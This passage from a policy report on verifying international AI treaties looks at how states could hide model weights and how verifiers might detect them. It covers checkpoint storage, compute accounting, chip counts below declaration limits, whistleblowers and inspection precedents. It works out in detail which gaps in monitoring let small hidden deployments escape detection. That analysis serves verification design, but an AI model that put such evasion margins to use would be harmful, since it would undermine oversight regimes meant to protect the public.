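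Sealed storage keeps the evidence and makes it harder to steal. The developer encrypts the checkpoints, and only the trusted machines can decrypt them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that could do this, with an AI chip and a security processor in an enclosure that erases its secret keys if anyone tampers with it. Only chosen devices could decrypt the weights. The researchers expect early versions may have to compromise on security. Until such hardware is available, the developer and verifier could split the key so that neither can open the archive alone.

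| Approach | Storage in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every checkpoint | 2.8 PB | 200 copies to protect |
| Keep hashes only | 6.4 kilobytes | The verifier can't re-run individual segments |
| Keep every tenth checkpoint | 280 TB | Each re-run is expensive, and a cheater can group its changes |
| Keep segments the verifier draws | 180 TB for 10, up to 900 TB for 50 | Later verifiers can't choose other segments |
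| Check during training, then delete | Only checkpoints awaiting a check, plus hashes | Later verifiers have to trust the first check |
| Seal every checkpoint | 2.8 PB, encrypted | The hardware is immature, and losing the key destroys the evidence |

The best approach is probably a combination in which the verifier checks segments during training, and the developer then deletes most of the checkpoints but keeps all the hashes and a random sample of the checkpoints in sealed storage. The sample should include some segments the first verifier didn't re-run, so that a second verifier can look for fraud the first missed. The two sides should also agree on a date for destroying the key, and postpone it only if there is an open dispute about the run.

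## Testing a claim that no unlisted copies exist

Re-running training can confirm how a developer made the models it declared, but it can't reveal a model missing from the declaration. A regulator or treaty partner may therefore want an assurance that no copies exist outside the registry. The developer can easily sign such a statement, but to check it, the verifier would have to rule out every place where a copy could be.

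### Why a search can't settle the question

The argument that a search cannot prove there are no unlisted copies has three premises: a full copy fits on small media, someone can make one without leaving a mark on the original, and stored data gives off no signal that anyone could detect from a distance. If all three hold, a verifier who searches every known building and finds nothing learns only that those buildings hold no copy that the search could recognise.

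The premise about size holds for a single usable model, which is all a cheater needs. Even a model with ten trillion parameters would take up only 5 TB at 4 bits per parameter, a sixth of a 30 TB disk. A whole archive is harder to conceal because somebody has to buy, fill and store the disks, and the 456 copies in the earlier example would need 190 of them.

Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, but the surrounding systems may log the copying. Those logs are useful only if they covered the right disk at the right time and the holder could not alter them later. Before inspectors arrive, a state that controls its own data centres could leave gaps in the logs or change them. Logs are therefore least reliable for models that already exist when monitoring begins. For later models, the verifier can collect a hash of the logs every day, so that nobody can rewrite old entries unnoticed.

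The premise that a hidden copy gives off no signals holds while the copy sits on a disk in storage. But using the copy requires chips and electricity, which others may detect. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that data centres and chips are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint. The premise also leaves out the person who made the copy, who may reveal it, as may a colleague.

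The argument therefore succeeds against proof by search, but a failed search is still some evidence. Suppose a verifier initially puts the chance of a hidden copy at 20 percent and thinks a search would find such a copy 30 percent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15 percent.

Four independent checks, each with the same 30 percent detection rate, would reduce it to about 6 percent. But the checks may not be independent, since a holder who prepares for one may be ready for the others too. More checks would reduce the figure further, but never to zero.

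### Controlling the weights from the start

A verifier can be more confident that a new model has no unlisted copies if monitoring begins before training. The verifier records the hash of each saved checkpoint, and all data leaving the site passes through a few monitored exits. Any site that receives an authorised copy has to follow the same rules. The verifier can then test the narrower claim that no copy left by an unrecorded route by examining the exits and their logs.

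The weight enclaves in the draft SL5 standard would provide much of the necessary equipment. But the standard is designed to stop thieves, and a treaty would also have to guard against the owner, who runs the building and employs the guards. The monitoring must also be continuous, because stricter controls after a one-day failure would not remove any copy made that day.

Tying decryption to approved chips gives some protection even if a file leaves the site. The developer encrypts the weights when training produces them and releases the key only to chips that can prove which software they are running. This relies on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, and Confidential Computing, which lets the chip work on data without exposing it to the machine's operator. Someone who copied the encrypted file could not run it elsewhere, so the verifier could focus on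 tracking keys and approved chips.

Baker and colleagues think such features, or devices that monitor the traffic between chips, might let a verifier confirm that a frontier model remains contained and that all its uses are known. But they expect that attackers could break current versions of Confidential Computing, and a state might not trust chips from a rival's supplier. The method also does not address unencrypted copies made before the controls began.

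Scher describes a complementary control that restricts the chips instead of the weights. Each chip would run only models on an approved list, so it would not run an unlisted copy, even an unencrypted one. The chip would have to identify the model it was loading, which is difficult with today's proprietary hardware and software. The closest precedent, the digital rights management that publishers use against pirated films and software, has a poor record. The control also would have no effect on chips outside the monitoring system.

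### Accounting for computing power

Because stored weights are hard to find, most verification proposals focus on the chips that would run them. Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, in which the verifier tries to show that declared, permitted work uses up the capacity of all known AI chips, leaving too little for a large violation. They prefer this to accounting for electricity, which has many other uses, or for stored data and algorithms, which take up much less space than chips.

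They divide the verifier's task into four goals:

- Confirm that the declared work took place as described.
- Confirm that this work followed the rules.
- Show that known data centres did no large-scale work that they failed to declare.
- Show that nobody has a large hidden data centre, or many scattered chips working as one.

A cheater will look for the goal that the verifier checks least well, so the whole system is about as reliable as the check on that goal.

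None of these goals requires finding stored weights. The declarations would include the weights of models that developers trained or ran at large scale, but a model that has been on a disk since before the agreement doesn't count as either trained or run. "Undeclared use" in this literature means undeclared computing. A state could therefore pass every check while holding an archive of weights that it was never asked to declare.

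In its simplest form, the calculation is

unexplained capacity = capacity of known chips − capacity used by declared work.

Suppose a monitored data centre has 10,000 chips and the verifier can account for 97 percent of their capacity. The other 3 percent equals 300 chips. Even if each were twice as fast as an H100, they would need more than six years to repeat a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations. A 3 percent error is therefore tolerable if the aim is to rule out secret frontier training.

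A gap of 300 unaccounted-for chips is far too large to rule out a hidden copy. Those chips could hold 27 running instances of a one-trillion-parameter model at 16 bits, or 100 at 4 bits. To notice a single 4-bit instance, the verifier would have to account for more than 99.97 percent of the capacity. Baker and colleagues accept that small deployments could go undetected within the margin of error of power meters and similar sensors, and they limit their proposal to work that occupies thousands of chips for several months.

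### How many chips a hidden copy needs

The number of chips needed to hold a model is its size divided by the memory of one chip, rounded up. For one trillion parameters on chips with 192 GB each, the calculation for the weights alone is:

| Format | Size of the weights | Size ÷ 192 GB | Chips needed | Memory left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2,000 GB | 10.4 | 11 | 112 GB |
| 4 bits | 500 GB | 2.6 | 3 | 76 GB |

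The leftover memory has to hold everything else, including the temporary data stored for each conversation and the scaling factors in the 4-bit format. A service with many users would need more than the minimum number of chips, but a few people could manage with about that many.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would monitor all but the smallest groups of chips. The limit is the computing power of 16 H100s or their total memory, 1,280 GB. The 11 chips have 2,112 GB in total and would have to be declared. The 3 chips have only 576 GB, so they would not have to be declared unless each was more than five times as fast as an H100. Six chips, enough for two 4-bit instances, would also stay under the memory limit.

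The treaty's drafters chose 16 partly because smaller groups are hard to find. In his later paper, Scher calls clusters of around 8 H100s effectively undetectable because he knows of no method that could reliably find them all. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, enough for the 4-bit copy.

A hidden copy becomes easier to detect as more people use it. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or about 2 × 10^12 operations for this model. An H100 sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second could produce about 200 tokens per second. The last column below assumes each user receives 2,000 tokens a day.

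| Undeclared H100s | How hard they are to find, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues | Users a hidden copy could serve |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | About 860 million |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | About 86 million |
| 1,000 | Unclear | About 8.6 million |
| 100 | Close to the point where finding them becomes quite difficult | About 860,000 |

These figures are rough. Chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train models, which would reduce the number of users. A model that uses only some of its weights for each token could serve more. Chip monitoring should still prevent a state from secretly offering a hidden model to its whole population. But it could easily miss an instance used by a small team, and a small team may be enough to design a weapon or plan a cyberattack.

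### What each layer of verification could reveal

Baker and colleagues describe six verification layers, each of which could in principle meet all four goals alone. They wanted several so that one could catch a violation another missed. They designed the layers to detect large-scale computing, and the third column adapts them to an archived copy.

| Layer | How it works | Could it reveal a copy that nobody is running? | Main difficulty |
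|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of their work for confidential analysis | No | Existing chips may be insecure and need replacing |
| Network taps | Trusted devices intercept data passing between chips | No | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show whether declared work adds up | No | Small workloads disappear in the margin of error |
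| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Yes, if somebody who knows reports it | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Verifiers question staff and compare their answers | Yes, if somebody admits it or the answers conflict | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | States use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Yes, if somebody writes or talks about it | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

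The layers that monitor hardware can detect a copy only while it runs, so evidence of an idle archive is most likely to come from people. Governments could also introduce whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work sooner than the other layers. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. But they doubt that whistleblowers and interviews would reliably expose small deployments, because so few people need to take part. Hiding a disk also takes few people, so these methods would not reliably expose that either.

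### Witnesses and interviews

The chance that somebody reports a hidden copy depends heavily on how many people know about it. If n people know, and each has an independent probability p of reporting it in any one year, the chance of at least one report within t years is

1 − (1 − p)^(n × t).

Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 2 percent chance of revealing it each year. Over five years, the chance that at least one person reveals it is about 26 percent if 3 people know and 64 percent if 10 know. With 100 people, it is almost certain. A government would pick its most loyal staff, so the true chance for a small group is probably lower. The calculation still suggests that a shelved model that a large team once worked on is harder to keep secret than a copy made by two administrators.

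Payments and protection can increase p. Scher uses the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, as a model. The Commission offers informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The 2025 draft agreement would ban retaliation against witnesses, void any confidentiality contract that prevents them from reporting a violation, and offer asylum to them and their families. It leaves out payments because its drafters thought governments might see them as bribing citizens to betray their country.

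Interviewers need to ask specific questions, because "Are there any hidden copies?" invites a simple no. If the verifier has a registry, they can ask several engineers separately about who approved a particular model's last backup, where the backup disks went and who held the keys, then compare the answers with each other and with the registry. Without a registry, they have much less to compare. Scher suggests that officials from the interviewed employee's home country could oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, but their presence might frighten a witness into silence. Scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, so interviewers can't count on them to catch lies.

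### Inspecting undeclared places

Before the 1990s, the IAEA's nuclear inspections concentrated on material and facilities that states had declared. Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accepted these inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that it had also been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, including work at a site they had been visiting regularly. Inspectors could correctly account for all the material at a declared facility and still miss forbidden work in another building.

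The IAEA then began to look for what states had left out of their declarations. In North Korea, the agency's measurements did not match the country's account of its plutonium, and intelligence from member states pointed to undeclared sites. In 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, but suspended the withdrawal before it took effect. The inspectors did not get the access they wanted, but other governments learned a great deal from the refusal.

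In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. They can visit places beyond the declared facilities to look for undeclared material and can interview operators there. They can also swab surfaces, since handling uranium tends to leave tiny particles behind.

Nothing comparable to these particles would show an inspector that a disk once held model weights. Copying weights also takes only a computer and a disk, rather than the large plant needed to enrich uranium. The Iraqi case therefore probably makes AI inspections look easier than they would be. Its more useful lesson is that a verifier should seek information from outside the declaration and have the right to follow it up.

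The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, and the host may not refuse. Scher points out that no state has ever used this right. It might still discourage cheating, but there is no record of how well it would work in a dispute.

The draft superintelligence agreement includes a more restricted version of this idea. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision to inspect. In the meantime, other countries could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But the decision would require consensus in an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory.

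A day's delay makes little difference to a search for a hall full of chips, but a disk can easily be moved in that time. A challenge inspection is therefore much more likely to find a hidden copy if a witness has identified the building and the machine. Even then, the file may be encrypted, and inspectors would need the holder's cooperation to learn what it contains. The agreement should treat an unjustified refusal to decrypt it as a violation. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear verification already allows inspectors to presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate.

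### Existing models in the draft agreement

The 2025 draft is the most detailed of the proposed treaties, though its drafters acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will to adopt it. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. States would have to declare their larger clusters of chips within 120 days, giving locations, types, quantities and any available serial numbers, and update the list at least every 90 days. None of its fifteen articles requires a state to declare or delete stored weights.

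The drafters counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 whose training had exceeded 10^24 operations. Because developers had published the weights of many of them, the drafters concluded that it wasn't feasible to stop people from using these models, but thought it was feasible to prevent large modifications. The draft therefore treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training and bans it above 10^23 operations. Monitored data centres could keep running old models.

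This rule would apply to archived checkpoints. Suppose a developer stopped a planned run of 5 × 10^25 operations at checkpoint 160 of 200. Finishing it would take another 10^25 operations, 100 times the limit, so the developer could legally keep the checkpoint but not complete the training.

In their treatment of weights, the drafters assumed that existing models are not very dangerous to run. They wrote that, as of August 2025, running existing AI systems did not obviously seem able to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. They warned that if a model could cause catastrophic harm just by running, governments would need more invasive controls. By 2026, Scher had come to expect that AI systems would be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. A cheater would then need only unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable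 enough model, so a hidden archive would matter much more than the draft allows for.

Some of its provisions could form the basis of a registry. For training runs above 10^22 operations, inspectors would have to be present to approve them, and the developer would have to hand over checkpoints on request. The inspectors could also record the hash of each finished model and ask where its copies went. In a suggested earlier stage of cooperation, countries would voluntarily report how many large-scale models they had. These reports would not show how many copies of each model existed, but they would give later inspectors a baseline.

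### Leaving an agreement with a stored model

A state that leaves an agreement can keep its knowledge, including any weights it still has. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the state must give up its larger chip clusters and other "ASI-enabling assets" (ASI is artificial superintelligence) or make them permanently inoperable. The draft gives chipmaking equipment as an example of these assets. Weights might also qualify, but the draft does not name them. The state must also help others certify that it will be unable to deploy dangerous AI systems. This would be difficult to certify without a list of the models it holds.

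Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a much shorter notice period of four months. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement obtaining enough chips to catch up and starting to build a data centre, in which case members would need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. In recommending this period, Finke does not consider that stored models could give a withdrawing state a head start.

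Unlisted copies could give a state that withdraws from the agreement a considerable head start. Suppose the state has 10,000 H100s and wants a model that takes 5 × 10^25 operations to train. It would need about 145 days to train the model from scratch, but only 29 if it had kept a resumable checkpoint from four-fifths of the way through. With the finished weights, it could start running the model immediately. Finke assumes that members can't switch off each other's chips, so a withdrawing state might already have a data centre ready. The other members would then have less time to respond than the time it takes to build a data centre would suggest.

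A state planning to use its stored models after it leaves would have an obvious reason to lie about them, so requiring it to list or delete them would not solve this. Negotiators should assume that a withdrawing state has kept the finished weights of every model it ever trained. Under the draft agreement, removing the state's chips would still stop it from using those models on a large scale, though small clusters below the declaration limit could remain.

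### Why declarations are still worth requiring

When states sign their declarations, a verifier cannot tell an honest state's accurate list from a dishonest state's false one. A declaration matters more later, when new evidence appears. For example, an engineer might find an archive of model weights in a disused server room. If the agreement has no rule on stored weights, the engineer would need evidence that somebody had trained or used a model illegally to show wrongdoing. If the state had to declare its copies and left this one out, the engineer could expose a violation by reporting the archive's location.

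The draft agreement protects people who report false declarations, but it doesn't require states to declare stored weights, so this protection does little for a witness to a hidden archive. Requiring states to declare stored weights would need no new technology. It would give interviewers specific statements to test and make it harder for a government to claim later that everyone knew about the archive.

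A verifier should still investigate before accusing anyone. If the hash of a suspicious file matches a known model, the file is a copy of that model, but the match does not show who made the copy or whether senior officials knew. The file could be a forgotten snapshot. An agreement should therefore give states a period to correct mistakes without penalty and treat a prompt correction differently from an omission that a witness reveals. Otherwise, a state that finds a stray copy would have a reason to hide it.

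The declaration should exclude published weights, since anyone may have them. For other models above an agreed threshold, it should list each set of weights and the number of copies. It need not give their locations, because a thief or hostile state could use that information. The declaring state could keep the full registry and give the verifier only its hash, which would commit the state to that version. After a credible report about a building, inspectors could ask to see the entries for that building and check that they match the earlier hash.

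Several people should sign the declaration. For restrictions on research, Scher proposes that organisations submit regular statements from five or more employees in different divisions. The precedent is the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify company accounts and can face criminal penalties for false statements. Scher considers such statements cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. For a registry of weights, the signatories should include the people who run the storage, the backups and the encryption keys, since they would be the hardest to hide a copy from. Any signatory who knew of a hidden copy would have to sign a false statement, refuse to sign or report the copy.
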